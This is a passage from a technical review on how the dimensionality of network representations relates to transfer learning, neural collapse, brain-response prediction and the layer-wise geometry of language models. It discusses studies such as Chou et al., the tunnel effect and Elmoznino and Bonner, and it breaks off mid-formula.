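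For each combination of architecture, optimiser and new dataset, the study correlated probe accuracy with measures taken only on CIFAR-10 images. The table gives the range of correlations over 16 such settings, 14 with CIFAR-100 as the new dataset and two with ImageNet. Effective dimension, utility and radius are the three GLUE quantities that determine how easily a hyperplane separates the training classes.

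| Measure on CIFAR-10 test images | Lowest correlation | Highest correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Effective dimension | 0.62 | 0.95 |
| Utility | 0.62 | 0.94 |
| Numerical rank within classes | 0.30 | 0.89 |
| Participation ratio within classes | 0.20 | 0.94 |
| Within-class variance relative to between-class variance | −0.50 | 0.89 |
| Effective radius | −0.93 | 0.38 |
| Test accuracy | −0.96 | 0.76 |

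Every measure of within-class dimension correlated positively with transfer performance in all 16 settings, so networks with lower-dimensional classes tended to transfer worse. The correlation between test accuracy and transfer performance was positive in some settings and negative in others. Among VGG-19 networks trained with stochastic gradient descent, those that did better on CIFAR-10 did much worse on CIFAR-100.

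The evidence on tightness is mixed. A smaller effective radius, meaning a tighter class relative to the position of its centre, went with better transfer in 13 of the 16 settings. But a larger average distance between images of one class, another measure of size, went with better transfer in all 16. Dimension was therefore a more consistent predictor than tightness in this experiment.

Low effective dimension makes the training classes easier to separate, but it is also a warning sign of poor transfer. Chou and colleagues suggest that it reflects overspecialisation, in which a network relies on a few features that are sufficient for ten classes but of little use for a hundred others. The experiment does not establish that low dimension causes poor transfer, because the networks in each setting also differ in learning rate and weight decay, either of which could affect both dimension and transfer.

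Chou and colleagues point out that dimension is informative only among networks that have learned the original task about equally well, since untrained networks have very high-dimensional classes but generalise poorly. The pattern also did not extend to corrupted images of the training classes, where test accuracy was the best predictor.

### Choosing between two sets of ImageNet weights

Chou and colleagues then tested the measures on networks that other people had trained, using the PyTorch library, which offers two sets of weights for many ImageNet architectures. The newer set (v2) has the higher ImageNet accuracy. They measured effective dimension and utility on ImageNet images for both sets in 20 architectures. If one set was higher on both measures by more than the estimation error, they predicted that it would transfer better, and otherwise they made no prediction. They checked the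 predictions with linear probes on nine image datasets, including ones of flowers, aircraft, textures and skin lesions.

The older weights often transferred better. For one small RegNet, a convolutional network, the newer weights raised ImageNet accuracy from 78.0% to 80.9% but lowered the effective dimension from 11.1 to 8.6. Probe accuracy fell from 53.9% to 40.6% on cars and from 42.8% to 25.9% on aircraft. Newer training recipes often include label smoothing, which trains the network towards slightly less than full confidence. Label smoothing was one of the changes that reduced transfer on most datasets in Kornblith and colleagues' experiments.

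Chou and colleagues report that their measures correctly predicted the better weights 73% of the time, compared with 37% for ImageNet accuracy. The 73% figure is 92 of 126 comparisons, which corresponds to 14 architectures and nine datasets, although their text mentions 15 models. Their conference slides list a fifteenth, a ResNeXt, with five correct predictions out of nine. Including it would lower the figure to 72% (97 of 135).

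The 37% appears to be 67 of 180 comparisons across all 20 architectures, while the 73% is based on 126 comparisons. In those 126, the weights with higher ImageNet accuracy are the better ones about 40 times, or 32%.

A more demanding baseline, always choosing the older weights, is right in 85 of the same 126 comparisons (67%). The measures are right in seven more. This entire gain comes from WideResNet-50, the only one of the 14 architectures for which they favoured the newer weights, and they were right about it on eight of nine datasets. The test is therefore strong evidence that ImageNet accuracy is a poor guide to which of these weights transfer better, but weak evidence that the measures can predict which of any two networks will transfer better. Other markers, such as the participation ratio and a measure of neural collapse, scored between 62% and 76%, alone or in pairs.

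The measures failed most clearly on the two largest vision transformers, where their predictions were right on one of nine datasets for ViT-H and four for ViT-L. For these models, the first set of weights is a pretrained network with only a new readout fitted to ImageNet, and the second comes from fine-tuning the whole network on ImageNet. Fine-tuning lowered ViT-H's effective dimension from 9.9 to 8.3, as the account predicts, but its probe accuracy on photographs of plant and animal species rose from 59.6% to 69.8%. The smaller ViT-B followed the prediction on seven datasets. In very large pretrained models, then, effective dimension can fall without a loss of transferable information.

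As in the experiments with different losses, the choice of weights mattered less when the whole network was retrained. Networks starting from either set reached similar accuracy on flowers and cars, though those starting from the older weights sometimes learned faster at first.

### The tunnel effect

Compression towards the output may make earlier layers transfer better than the last one. Masarczyk, Ostaszewski and colleagues (2023), in *The Tunnel Effect*, fitted linear probes to every layer of fully connected networks, VGGs and ResNets trained on small images. In a VGG-19 trained on CIFAR-10, a probe on the seventh layer reached 95% of the network's final accuracy. They called the layers up to that point the extractor and the remaining layers the tunnel.

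Inside the tunnel, the numerical rank of the representation (the number of covariance eigenvalues above a thousandth of the largest) fell to about the number of training classes. Masarczyk and colleagues then trained probes on the same networks' representations to classify ten CIFAR-100 classes. Accuracy on these new classes fell along with the rank across the tunnel's layers, and the best layer for transfer was usually the last one before the tunnel.

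The extractor's length depended on the task. Adding layers to a fully connected network lengthened only the tunnel, and training on fewer classes produced a longer tunnel and an earlier drop in transfer. The number of training images did not seem to matter, since a VGG-19 had a tunnel of the same length whether it was trained on CIFAR-10 or on CINIC-10, which also has ten classes but five times as many images.

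Harun, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *What Variables Affect Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Pretrained Models?*, found that the effect is far from universal. They trained 64 networks, fitted 8,604 probes, and scored each network by the probe accuracy of its last hidden layer on new classes as a percentage of the accuracy of its best layer. A score of 100% means no tunnel. On average over eight datasets, 39 networks scored below 80%, which Harun and colleagues call a strong tunnel, and only four scored 95% or more. Several choices in training and design changed the score:

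| Change | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|
| Adding random crops and flips to the training images | 64% | 78% |
| Deepening a VGG from 11 to 17 layers | 89% | 69% |
| Removing the first two pooling steps from VGGs trained on 32-pixel images | 65% | 84% |

The number of training classes had the largest effect on this score. Spreading 10,000 training images over 100 classes instead of ten greatly weakened the tunnel. With 100 classes, raising the number of images per class from 100 to 700 had little effect. All the networks trained on CIFAR had a tunnel, but most of eight widely used networks trained on the full 1,000-class ImageNet had none, and the two ResNet-50s had a weak one. Harun and colleagues therefore revised the hypothesis. In their version, the extractor grows with the diversity of the training data until no tunnel is left.

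Harun and colleagues also questioned whether the tunnel is a generic compressor. Masarczyk and colleagues had trained a network on half of the CIFAR-10 classes and then on the other half, and found that they could swap the tunnels from the two stages without losing accuracy. When Harun and colleagues repeated this on 100 ImageNet classes, combining the extractor from the first stage with the tunnel from the second cut accuracy on the first 50 classes from 64% to 38%, so the later layers had learned something specific to their classes.

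ImageNet networks have no tunnel, yet many v2 weights transfer poorly. These findings are compatible because Harun and colleagues' score compares a layer only with other layers of the same network. A network whose last layer is its best can still transfer worse than another network, and a network with poor features throughout would score 100%.

### The dispute over neural collapse

Complete neural collapse would seem to be the worst case for transfer. Yet Galanti, György and Hutter (2021), in *On the Role of Neural Collapse in Transfer Learning*, argued that collapse explains why transfer works. For two classes with means $m_1$ and $m_2$ and total variances $\sigma_1^2$ and $\sigma_2^2$, they defined

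$$V = \frac{\sigma_1^2 + \sigma_2^2}{2\,\|m_1 - m_2\|^2}$$

which goes to zero as the classes collapse. They proved that if $V$ is small on the training images, it is also small on new images of the same classes, provided there are many images per class. They then treated the training classes as a random sample from a larger population of classes. The average $V$ for two new classes exceeds the average for the training classes by at most a term that shrinks as the number of training classes grows.

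A small $V$ on the new classes makes them easy to learn. With $k$ new classes and $n$ labelled images of each, a rule that assigns every image to the nearest class average has an expected error of at most

$$16\,(k-1)\,V\left(1 + \frac{1}{n}\right)$$

If each class is a spherical cloud in $p$ dimensions, $1/p$ replaces the 1 in the brackets. With five classes, five images of each and $V = 0.01$, the general bound is an almost useless 77%, but the bound for spherical clouds in 256 dimensions is 13%. So even in the theory that supports collapse, the bound is tighter when the remaining variation is spread over many directions, which agrees with Sorscher and colleagues' few-shot theory.

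The step from old classes to new ones relies on the demanding assumption that every network training might produce keeps the means of any two classes, including new ones, some minimum distance apart. A network that maps two unfamiliar breeds of dog to almost the same point comes close to violating this assumption, and this is the failure that critics of collapse have in mind.

Galanti and colleagues tested the prediction by training networks on 5 to 60 randomly chosen classes from four datasets. Training on more classes made the task harder and so increased $V$ on those classes, but it reduced $V$ on new classes and raised few-shot accuracy. The networks that transferred best therefore showed the least collapse on their own training classes. This agrees with Kornblith and colleagues' findings, but the two groups drew opposite lessons about collapse, and part of their disagreement is about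 where to measure it.

*Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, by Hui, Belkin and Nakkiran, also distinguishes collapse on training images from collapse on test images. Larger training sets led to stronger collapse on test images but weaker collapse on training images. Hui and colleagues report experiments in which more collapse on the training set went with worse transfer. They also dispute that Galanti and colleagues observed collapse on new data. By their definition, the variance must vanish as training continues on a training set of fixed size, so a variance that only shrinks as data are added does not qualify. They are right about the term "collapse", but the bound on few-shot error needs only a small $V$.

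The similarity between the new classes and the training classes probably matters too. Galanti and colleagues' theorem assumes that both come from the same population, whereas Kornblith and colleagues moved from general ImageNet categories to specialised ones, such as car models. The effect of the number of labelled examples is less clear. Kornblith and colleagues cite two few-shot studies with opposite results. Accuracy rose with greater class separation in one and with a loss that reduced separation in the other.

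Later work has deliberately tried to reduce collapse. Harun, Gallardo and Kanan (2025), in *Controlling Neural Collapse Enhances Out-of-Distribution Detection and Transfer Learning*, first compared the layers of a VGG-17 trained on 100 ImageNet classes. More collapsed layers transferred worse (a correlation of −0.60) but were better at detecting images that belonged to none of the training classes (0.77), because such images are easy to distinguish when each training class forms a tight cluster.

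They then split the network in two. In the encoder, which is the main part, a penalty pushes each activation vector away from its nearest neighbour in the batch, and a different normalisation method replaces batch normalisation. A small block of frozen layers after the encoder produces the collapse that helps detection. The table compares ordinary networks with the new encoders. A higher variance ratio means less collapse, and the error is the average for linear probes on eight new datasets.

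| Network | Variance ratio, ordinary | Variance ratio, new encoder | Transfer error, ordinary | Transfer error, new encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-17 | 0.77 | 2.18 | 49.5% | 41.9% |
| ResNet-18 | 1.11 | 1.76 | 49.4% | 47.7% |
| ViT-Tiny | 2.47 | 5.77 | 52.7% | 52.6% |

Preventing collapse is evidently not enough to improve transfer. Less collapse came with better transfer in the VGG, slightly better transfer in the ResNet and no change in the vision transformer, even though the transformer's variance ratio more than doubled. The VGG's gain also depended on the normalisation. When the rest of the method was used with ordinary batch normalisation, the error was 52.0%, higher than the ordinary network's.

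One reason may be that total within-class variation is the wrong quantity to measure. *Directional Neural Collapse Explains Few-Shot Transfer in Self-Supervised Learning* (2026), which studies networks trained without labels, argues that few-shot transfer needs collapse only along the directions that separate classes, so variation in other directions can remain.

The error in separating two new classes depends on how their variance is spread across directions, as well as on its total. Suppose the class means are a distance of 1 apart and each class has a total variance of 1, so that $V = 1$. If all the variance lies along the line joining the means, a boundary halfway between them is half a standard deviation from each mean, and for Gaussian classes the error is 31%. If the same variance spreads evenly over 100 directions, the standard deviation along that line is 0.1, so the boundary is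 five standard deviations from each mean and the error is less than one in a million. A measure of total collapse is the same in both cases. This may be why the sign of such a measure's relationship with transfer varied across Chou and colleagues' 16 settings, while the sign for effective dimension did not.

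## Networks compared with recordings from brains

Neuroscientists also fit linear readouts to frozen networks, but to predict recorded brain responses instead of class labels. Among convolutional networks of similar design, layers with a higher participation ratio predict visual cortex responses better. This relation disappeared in a comparison of more varied networks and is weak in networks that process sound.

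### Predicting brain responses from a layer

The test is called an encoding model. Researchers show a set of images to an animal or a person and record the responses of neurons, or of voxels (the small blocks of tissue that a brain scanner measures). They also feed the images to a network and collect the activations of one layer in a matrix $X$, with a row for each image and a column for each unit. The recorded responses form a matrix $Y$ with a column for each neuron or voxel. A common version, which *Misalignment Between Backpropagation and the Hierarchy of Brain Responses to Images* (2026) uses, finds the weights $W$ by ridge regression:

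$$\min_W \; \|Y - XW\|^2 + \lambda\|W\|^2$$

The researchers then predict the responses to images left out of the fit and correlate the predictions with the recordings.

Neurons respond a little differently each time an animal sees the same image, so even a perfect model can't reach a correlation of 1 with the recordings. Many studies therefore divide the model's correlation by the reliability of the recordings. If the correlation is 0.5 and the reliability is 0.8, squaring the ratio gives $(0.5/0.8)^2 = 0.39$, meaning that the network explains 39% of the variance that a perfect model could explain.

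An encoding model is a linear readout whose target is a neuron's response, so the theory of linear readouts applies. *Beyond Prediction Accuracy* (2026) points out that the model's score doesn't show which dimensions of the brain's response the network has captured, so two networks can reach the same score by predicting different dimensions. The held-out images usually resemble the images used for fitting. According to *How well do models of visual cortex generalize to out of distribution*, it was unknown how well such models predict responses to other kinds of image.

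### The relation in 568 convolutional layers

Elmoznino and Bonner ran this test on 568 convolutional layers from 46 networks, mostly ResNet-18s and ResNet-50s. Some networks were trained to classify objects, some were trained on tasks that need no labels, and some had random weights. The training images came from ImageNet or Taskonomy, a collection of indoor scenes. For each layer, Elmoznino and Bonner averaged each channel over the image and computed the participation ratio on 10,000 ImageNet photographs.

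The main recordings came from 168 sites in the inferior temporal cortex (IT), a late stage of visual processing that supports object recognition. The recordings are from two macaques that viewed 3,200 images of objects pasted onto natural scenes. Network layers with a higher participation ratio predicted IT responses better, and the correlation was strong. The correlation also held among layers at the same depth, which have the same ambient dimension, and separately among untrained, supervised and self-supervised networks. Brain scans of four people who viewed 810 objects gave a similar result for the lateral occipital region, which also supports object recognition.

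The relation was weaker in most other visual areas and absent in macaque V1, the first visual area of the cortex. Elmoznino and Bonner suggest this is because the V1 recordings used simple synthetic textures and because V1 neurons respond largely to edges, which even low-dimensional networks detect. Each area may also have its own best dimension. When they fitted inverted-U curves to each area, the dimension that gave the best prediction rose from V1 to V2 and from V4 to IT.

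Each network contributed about 12 of the 568 layers, so the layers are not independent pieces of evidence. The comparison at a fixed depth is more convincing because it mostly compares different networks. But those networks also differ in training task, so the comparison doesn't isolate dimension as the cause.

### Why extra dimensions could help by coverage alone

Elmoznino and Bonner used simulations to work out what relation to expect. In these simulations, the brain and the network each encode a sample of directions from one large space of image features, with added noise. Networks can differ in their participation ratio and in alignment, the tendency of their high-variance directions to match the brain's. There are three regimes:

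- **Alignment regime.** Networks differ a lot in alignment and little in dimension, so dimension is unrelated to the score. Most research on brain models implicitly assumes this.
- **Joint regime.** Alignment depends on dimension, so the score peaks at some low or intermediate dimension. This is what one would expect if compression made networks more like the brain.
- **Dimensionality regime.** Networks differ widely in dimension and all have at least moderate alignment, so the score rises with dimension.

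Suppose images vary equally along 1,000 independent directions and a brain area encodes 50 of them. A network that encodes 50 randomly chosen directions shares 2.5 of them with the brain area on average, so with enough images for the fit it explains 5% of the area's variance. A network that encodes 500 random directions shares 25 on average and explains 50%. A network that encodes the same 50 directions as the brain area explains all of the variance.

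The measurements in IT look like the dimensionality regime. They provide little information about the dimension of the brain itself, which is 50 in this example whichever network one uses. Elmoznino and Bonner make the same point. High-dimensional networks could also predict well just because they cover more possibilities, without being more similar to the brain.

### Fifty new categories

Elmoznino and Bonner then tested whether the same layers could learn new categories. From the larger ImageNet-21k collection, they chose 50 object categories that were absent from all the networks' training data. They used 50 images per category to form prototypes and assigned 50 others to the nearest prototype, as Sorscher and colleagues did. The score was mean reciprocal rank, in which an image earns 1 point if the right prototype is nearest, 1/2 if second nearest, and so on. Layers with a higher participation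 ratio scored substantially better.

Drawing on the few-shot theory, Elmoznino and Bonner suggest an explanation: when a category's variation is spread over more directions, less of it lies along the line joining two category centres. They measured the average distance of a category's points from its centre along this line, divided by the category's radius. Among layers of the same architecture and depth, this ratio fell as the participation ratio rose.

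With 50 images per category, the prototypes are already fairly accurate, so the benefit probably comes from this smaller overlap rather than from the better averages that matter when there are only one or two examples. The link to the theory is indirect because the theory concerns the dimension within a class, while Elmoznino and Bonner measured the dimension of all images pooled. Their set also includes untrained networks and early layers, which tend to have lower dimension and probably classify worse, so part of the trend may reflect training and depth.

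Elmoznino and Bonner think that earlier work favoured compression because it judged networks by accuracy on a fixed set of classes. That test rewards networks for discarding variation that the brain may keep, such as an object's pose. *Factorized visual representations in the primate visual system and deep neural networks* supports this idea with a different measure. In that study, networks that were highly invariant to pose predicted neural responses noticeably less well.

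### A null result across 224 models

Conwell, Prince and colleagues (2024), in *A large-scale examination of inductive biases shaping high-level visual representation*, compared 224 vision models in over 1.8 billion regressions. Models with very different architectures and training objectives predicted brain responses almost equally well, and the images used in training made the largest difference. According to Elmoznino and Bonner, who discuss an earlier preprint of the study, trained networks had a higher participation ratio than untrained ones, but among trained networks this ratio was unrelated to how well they predicted brain responses.

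Elmoznino and Bonner reply that the null result is unsurprising because the models included convolutional networks, transformers and networks with neither convolutions nor attention, and used various normalisation layers. Architecture affects the eigenspectrum directly, so they advise comparing participation ratios only between similar networks.

This is plausible, but it narrows their claim. If dimension is comparable only within a family of networks, it can't explain why one family predicts the brain better than another. Mixing architectures also doesn't always hide a relation, since the participation ratio correlated with accuracy across 52 ImageNet networks from 13 families.

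They also object that Conwell and colleagues' measure of dimension mixed the variety of features (channel variance) with variation in position (spatial variance). A convolutional layer applies each channel at every position in the image. A single edge-detecting channel on a 7-by-7 grid can produce up to 49 dimensions of activity because edges appear in different places, but it detects only one kind of feature. Averaging over positions before computing the participation ratio instead measures channel variance.

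The distinction is sensible, but it probably explains little of the disagreement. When Elmoznino and Bonner included spatial variance for their own networks, the relation became weaker but didn't disappear. They also say they found their channel measure the most informative, and choosing a measure for that reason tends to make a correlation look stronger. Their encoding models used the full activation maps, so the averaged dimension isn't the dimension of the representation that made the predictions.

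The studies also differ in which layers and networks they sampled, and this may matter more. Conwell and colleagues used only the best layer of each model, while Elmoznino and Bonner used layers of every depth and included networks trained only on indoor scenes. Elmoznino and Bonner's sample therefore includes many mediocre predictors, among which dimension can have a larger effect. Both results could hold if having too few dimensions limits a network's predictions, but other properties determine the ranking among good layers of good networks. Measuring channel dimension within each architecture family of the larger set would test this.

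Yu and colleagues report that networks with lower local intrinsic dimension align more strongly with the brain, but local intrinsic dimension can fall while the participation ratio rises.

### Audio models and the leading dimensions

Tuckute, Feather and colleagues (2023), in *Many but not all deep neural network audio models capture brain responses*, looked for the relation in hearing. They compared 19 neural networks, trained on tasks such as recognising words, speakers or background sounds, with brain scans of 28 people listening to 165 short natural sounds. Participation ratios ranged from about 1 to 65 across network stages and were 8.75 and 5.32 for the brain responses in the two sets of scans.

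The participation ratio accounted for 19% and 20% of the differences between stages in how well they predicted the two sets of scans. These differences were almost perfectly reproducible between the two sets ($R^2 = 0.98$), so measurement noise in the scores can't explain the rest. Networks with similar dimension varied widely in how well they predicted the brain, and those that predicted it well had a wide range of dimensions. The higher participation ratios are also underestimates, because they come from only 165 sounds. By Chun and colleagues' rule, a measured value of 65 corresponds to a true value of about 107. This underestimation shrinks the differences between high-dimensional stages but leaves their order mostly intact.

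Regression can pick a few useful dimensions out of many and ignore the rest. To test whether this explained the relation, Tuckute and colleagues repeated the comparison with representational similarity analysis, which fits no weights. This method measures how different the responses to each pair of sounds are in the network and in the brain, then correlates the two sets of differences. The relation was about as strong (15% and 18%), which is evidence against that explanation. Elmoznino and Bonner's result also held under this analysis.

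Representational similarity analysis is also biased, because it weights dimensions by their variance. Gauthaman, Ménard and Bonner (2025), in *Universal scale-free representations in human visual cortex*, found that a standard version is sensitive to only a handful of dimensions and can't distinguish low-dimensional from high-dimensional representations. Chen and Bonner (2025), in *Universal dimensions of visual representation*, reduced each of many vision networks to fewer than ten dimensions that recur across networks, with little effect on the networks' representational similarity to the brain. Given the bias of the analysis, the other dimensions could still be useful for predicting individual neurons or voxels.

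Which dimensions a network has seems to matter. *Characterizing Universal Object Representations Across Vision Models* compared 162 vision models and found that models with more widely shared dimensions better predicted which of three objects people would choose as the odd one out ($r = 0.76$).

### The eigenspectrum of visual cortex and the smoothness limit

The layers that best predicted IT in Elmoznino and Bonner's study had eigenspectra close to a power law with exponent 1, in which the variance of the $n$-th principal component is proportional to $1/n$. In *High-dimensional geometry of population responses in visual cortex*, Stringer, Pachitariu and colleagues (2019) had already reported a similar spectrum in mice. They recorded about 10,000 neurons in the visual cortex of awake mice viewing natural images, and the variance of the responses' principal components fell off as a power law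 with an exponent of 1.04. Natural images have a power-law spectrum of their own, but the responses still followed a power law after they removed this spectrum from the images.

Their explanation is a trade-off between efficiency and smoothness. Slow decay makes the code efficient because neurons carry different information, but if the decay is too slow, the code is no longer smooth and tiny changes in the image can dominate the activity.

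The limit is easiest to derive for a code that represents a single angle $\theta$ with waves $\cos k\theta$ and $\sin k\theta$, where a larger $k$ captures finer detail. A wave of frequency $k$ changes $k$ times as fast as the slowest wave, so it contributes $k^2$ times its variance to the code's squared sensitivity to a small change in $\theta$. If the variance falls as $k^{-\alpha}$, the total is the sum of $k^{2-\alpha}$, which is finite only if $\alpha > 3$. For stimuli that vary in $d$ dimensions, the number of waves up to frequency $k$ grows as $k^d$, so the $n$-th component has a frequency of about $n^{1/d}$. The total sensitivity is then proportional to

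$$\sum_n n^{2/d}\, n^{-\alpha}, \quad \text{which is finite only if } \alpha > 1 + \frac{2}{d}$$

The smallest allowed exponent is 3 for one-dimensional stimuli, 1.2 for ten-dimensional ones and close to 1 for natural images, which vary along very many dimensions. The theory therefore predicts faster decay for simpler sets of images, and Stringer and colleagues confirmed this in mice.

The argument sets a limit on how slowly variance can decay, but it doesn't show that a code near the limit generalises best. The limit isn't sharp in a finite network, where the sum is always finite, but if variance decays more slowly than the limit, sensitivity keeps growing as the layer gets wider. A spectrum at the limit isn't high-dimensional by every measure. An exact $1/n$ spectrum over 10,000 directions, for example, has a participation ratio of only 58.

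*Revisiting the high-dimensional geometry of population responses in the visual cortex* (2025) disputes the exponent reported for mice in 2019. It describes better estimators for noisy recordings with more neurons than trials. With these estimators, the spectrum in mouse V1 follows a broken power law, in which later components decay faster than early ones, and the dimension is substantially lower than the 2019 analysis suggested. *Increasing neural network robustness improves match to macaque V1 eigenspectrum* had found an exponent close to 1 in macaques, but from only 166 neurons. These results weaken the evidence that the brain operates exactly at the smoothness limit.

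Gauthaman and colleagues analysed brain scans of human participants who each viewed about 10,000 natural scenes several times. They found directions of activity using some of the images, then measured the variance along these directions that was consistent across repeated viewings of other images, which removes noise on average. This variance followed a power law across almost four orders of magnitude in the number of dimensions. The spectra were similar across visual areas and flattened only slightly from V1 to V4, so there was little sign that the visual system compresses or expands its representation from one area to the next.

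Much of this structure was common to different people. When Gauthaman and colleagues matched brains by anatomy alone, they found only about ten shared dimensions. After they rotated each person's activity to line up with another's, they detected shared dimensions over two orders of magnitude. This range was limited by the number of images that all participants had seen often enough, which was 766.

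They conclude that the dimensionality of visual cortex is ill-defined and probably unbounded, since more images keep revealing more dimensions. Here, dimensionality means the number of directions that carry some reliable signal. The fitted exponent was about 1.6, and a power law that steep has a participation ratio of about 4.5 however many directions it includes. The same spectrum can therefore be unbounded by one measure and very low-dimensional by another. The exponent depends on the estimator, so they warn against comparing it with the mouse value. They also note that other heavy-tailed distributions might fit the data, and that a curved surface with fewer intrinsic dimensions could produce the same linear spectrum.

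### Dimension and correct behaviour

None of these results show whether higher dimension helps an animal perform a task. The clearest evidence of this comes from a 2013 analysis of 237 neurons in the prefrontal cortex of two monkeys. The monkeys saw two objects one after the other and had to remember the objects and their order. They then either recognised the sequence or reproduced it by looking at the objects in order. Four possible first objects, three remaining second objects and two types of test gave 24 conditions.

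Much as Cover did, the researchers measured dimension by estimating how many of the $2^{24}$ ways of splitting the conditions into two groups a linear classifier could reliably reproduce from the neurons' activity, then taking the base-2 logarithm. The dimension reached its maximum of 24 when they enlarged the population by resampling the recorded neurons. Simulated neurons that each responded to only one aspect of the task gave fewer than eight dimensions. The difference came from neurons that respond to combinations, such as a cell that fires for one object only when it appears first and only in one type of test.

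When the monkeys made a mistake, the dimension dropped significantly because responses to combinations weakened, but a classifier could still identify both objects from the activity just as accurately. The researchers ruled out differences in the number of trials, average firing rates and the variability of single neurons as causes of the drop. The monkeys thus seem to have remembered the objects, but not in a format that a simple readout could use. This evidence is correlational, so it can't show whether the loss of dimension caused the mistakes.

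Two studies of people also link higher dimensionality to better performance. In *Higher-dimensional neural representations predict better episodic memory* (Sheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2022), 468 people learned to associate faces with names. In *Effective learning is accompanied by increasingly efficient dimensionality of whole-brain responses* (Tang, Mattar and colleagues, 2017), quick learners had higher-dimensional brain responses than slow ones.

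*Dimensionality and Topological Stability of Neural Representations in the Human Brain* (2025) reports repeated brain scans of students taking a university course, and finds that the relationship between intrinsic dimension and course performance differs by brain region. Students with lower intrinsic dimension in the angular gyrus, a region involved in abstract concepts, did better in the course, as did those with higher intrinsic dimension in the temporal fusiform cortex, which handles complex perception.

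This fits the idea that compression helps with a rule that applies to many cases, while perception needs many separate distinctions. But the students differ in many ways besides the dimension of their brain activity, and correlations of both signs can arise by chance when researchers test many regions. The pattern would be more convincing if it recurred with other students and courses.

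## Language models: dimension across layers and its link to performance

A language model predicts the next token from a vocabulary of tens of thousands, whereas an ImageNet classifier has 1,000 classes. Full neural collapse cannot occur in a typical layer, which has a few thousand units, because equally spaced class means for 50,000 tokens would need 49,999 dimensions. Many different tokens can also follow the same text, so contexts that share a next token need not have similar representations.

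The model produces an activation vector for every token in a prompt, so researchers must choose which vectors form the cloud. Some use the last token's vector from each of thousands of prompts, because in a model that processes text from left to right, only that vector can depend on the whole prompt. Others average the vectors within each prompt, and others use all the vectors from a single prompt.

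A few huge activations can also dominate the variance. Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, found that the first token's vector grows by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 in the middle layers of several models. Suppose a prompt has 100 tokens with perpendicular vectors of equal length. Their participation ratio, computed without subtracting the mean, is 100. Making the first vector 1,000 times as long lowers the ratio to 1.0002, even though the other 99 are unchanged.

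### A peak in the early and middle layers

*The geometry of hidden representations of large transformer models* (Valeriani, Doimo and colleagues, 2023) gave the first detailed account of dimension across the layers of large transformers, mostly for protein and image models. The team studied ESM-2, which fills in hidden parts of protein sequences, and iGPT, which predicts the next pixel of an image. They averaged each input's vectors over its positions and estimated the dimension of the averages with TwoNN. In the protein models the estimate peaked at 20 to 32 in the first third of the network, fell to between 5 and 7 for most of the remaining layers, and rose again near the output. The image models had a similar early peak, and the two larger ones reached a minimum of about 22 at around 40% of the depth.

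Valeriani and colleagues then measured the share of each point's nearest neighbours that had the same label. For distantly related proteins, this share was about 0.8 on the low-dimensional plateau and 0.4 in the last hidden layer. In the image models, it was highest near the minimum dimension. They proposed using the layer with the lowest dimension for other tasks, since finding it requires no labels. They also ran preliminary tests on two language models, using sentences from film reviews. In GPT-2-XL, the dimension had no second peak like the one near the end of the larger image models. In the 70-billion-weight Llama 2, it had three peaks and two minima, and neighbours most often shared a sentiment label at the first minimum, 30% of the way through the network.

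Cheng, Doimo and colleagues (2024) studied five language models in *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers* and reached a different conclusion. The models were OPT, Llama 3, Pythia, OLMo and Mistral, each with about seven billion weights and 32 layers of 4,096 units. The researchers took 20-token passages from novels, Wikipedia and a mixed collection of text, and applied Gride to the last-token representations of 10,000 passages at a time. They usually compared the distances to the 64th and 32nd nearest neighbours.

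In four of the models, the estimated intrinsic dimension began to peak at about layer 6 or 7 and had mostly come down by layer 20. In OPT, the peak ran from about layer 17 to layer 23. All five models had another, usually smaller peak near the output. Untrained models had no peak, the peak grew as Pythia trained, and the estimate stayed low in every layer when the researchers shuffled the tokens. By Schulte and Rügamer's theorem, the rise cannot be a gain in true intrinsic dimension, but these controls show that the estimate depends on something the models have learned about language.

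To find out what the peak layers represent, Cheng and colleagues trained small probes on every layer:

- **Surface form.** The probes predicted the length of a sentence or which of 1,000 words it contained. Accuracy fell at or before the start of the peak.
- **Syntax and meaning.** The probes detected two swapped words, two clauses in the wrong order, or a word replaced by a random one. Accuracy reached its maximum, or came close, within the peak and mostly stayed there.
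- **Transfer.** Linear classifiers for the sentiment of film reviews and for toxic comments also levelled off within the peak.

The peak layers of different models also arranged the passages similarly, so a passage's nearest neighbour in one model tended to be close to it in another.

Cheng and colleagues link meaning to the peak in dimension, while Valeriani and colleagues link it to the valley that follows. Cheng and colleagues think methods explain part of the difference, since Valeriani and colleagues averaged over positions and judged layers by nearest neighbours. A trained probe can pick out one useful direction and ignore the rest, whereas a distance adds up the differences along all directions. Irrelevant variation at the peak could therefore keep the neighbour test from detecting a label that a probe can find. If so, the information becomes available at the peak, and the later fall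 in dimension removes variation that obscures it.

### Earlier peaks and better prediction

Cheng and colleagues compared the peak in dimension with surprisal, the negative logarithm of the probability a model gave to the actual next token. Lower surprisal means better prediction. Across 15 pairings of a model with a text collection, an earlier peak was associated with lower surprisal (rank correlation 0.65, $p = 0.01$). A higher peak also tended to go with lower surprisal, but the correlation was weaker (−0.46, $p = 0.09$). They suggest that a model that finishes analysing the text in earlier layers has more layers left to refine its prediction.

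The 15 pairings come from only five models, and the peak starts at nearly the same layer for all three text collections, so the evidence on timing is closer to five data points than to 15. With five points, a rank correlation is significant at the 5% level only if the two rankings agree perfectly. The models also differ in training data and design, either of which could affect both the peak and the surprisal.

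Cheng and Antonello (2024), in *Evidence from fMRI Supports a Two-Phase Abstraction Process in Language Models*, divide the layers into two phases and report that the first, which they call composition, takes up fewer layers as training continues. This fits the idea that better models finish their analysis in earlier layers, but many other things also improve during training.

### Middle layers beat the last one

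Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025), in *Layer by Layer*, tested which layer gives the best features for other tasks. They compared models including Pythia, BERT (which is bidirectional) and Mamba (which replaces attention with a recurrent state). They used each layer's output as an embedding, a single vector representing a text, in 32 tasks such as classifying, clustering and matching sentences. Some intermediate layer beat the last one in nearly every task. The average improvement ranged from 2% to 16%, and the best layer was often about halfway through the model.

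They compared these scores with seven measures of representation quality. Three of them measure how the variance spreads over directions, one measures how sharply the path from token to token turns, and three measure how stable a representation is when someone adds typing errors to the text. The spread measures build on the matrix-based entropy

$$S_\alpha = \frac{1}{1-\alpha}\log\sum_i p_i^\alpha$$

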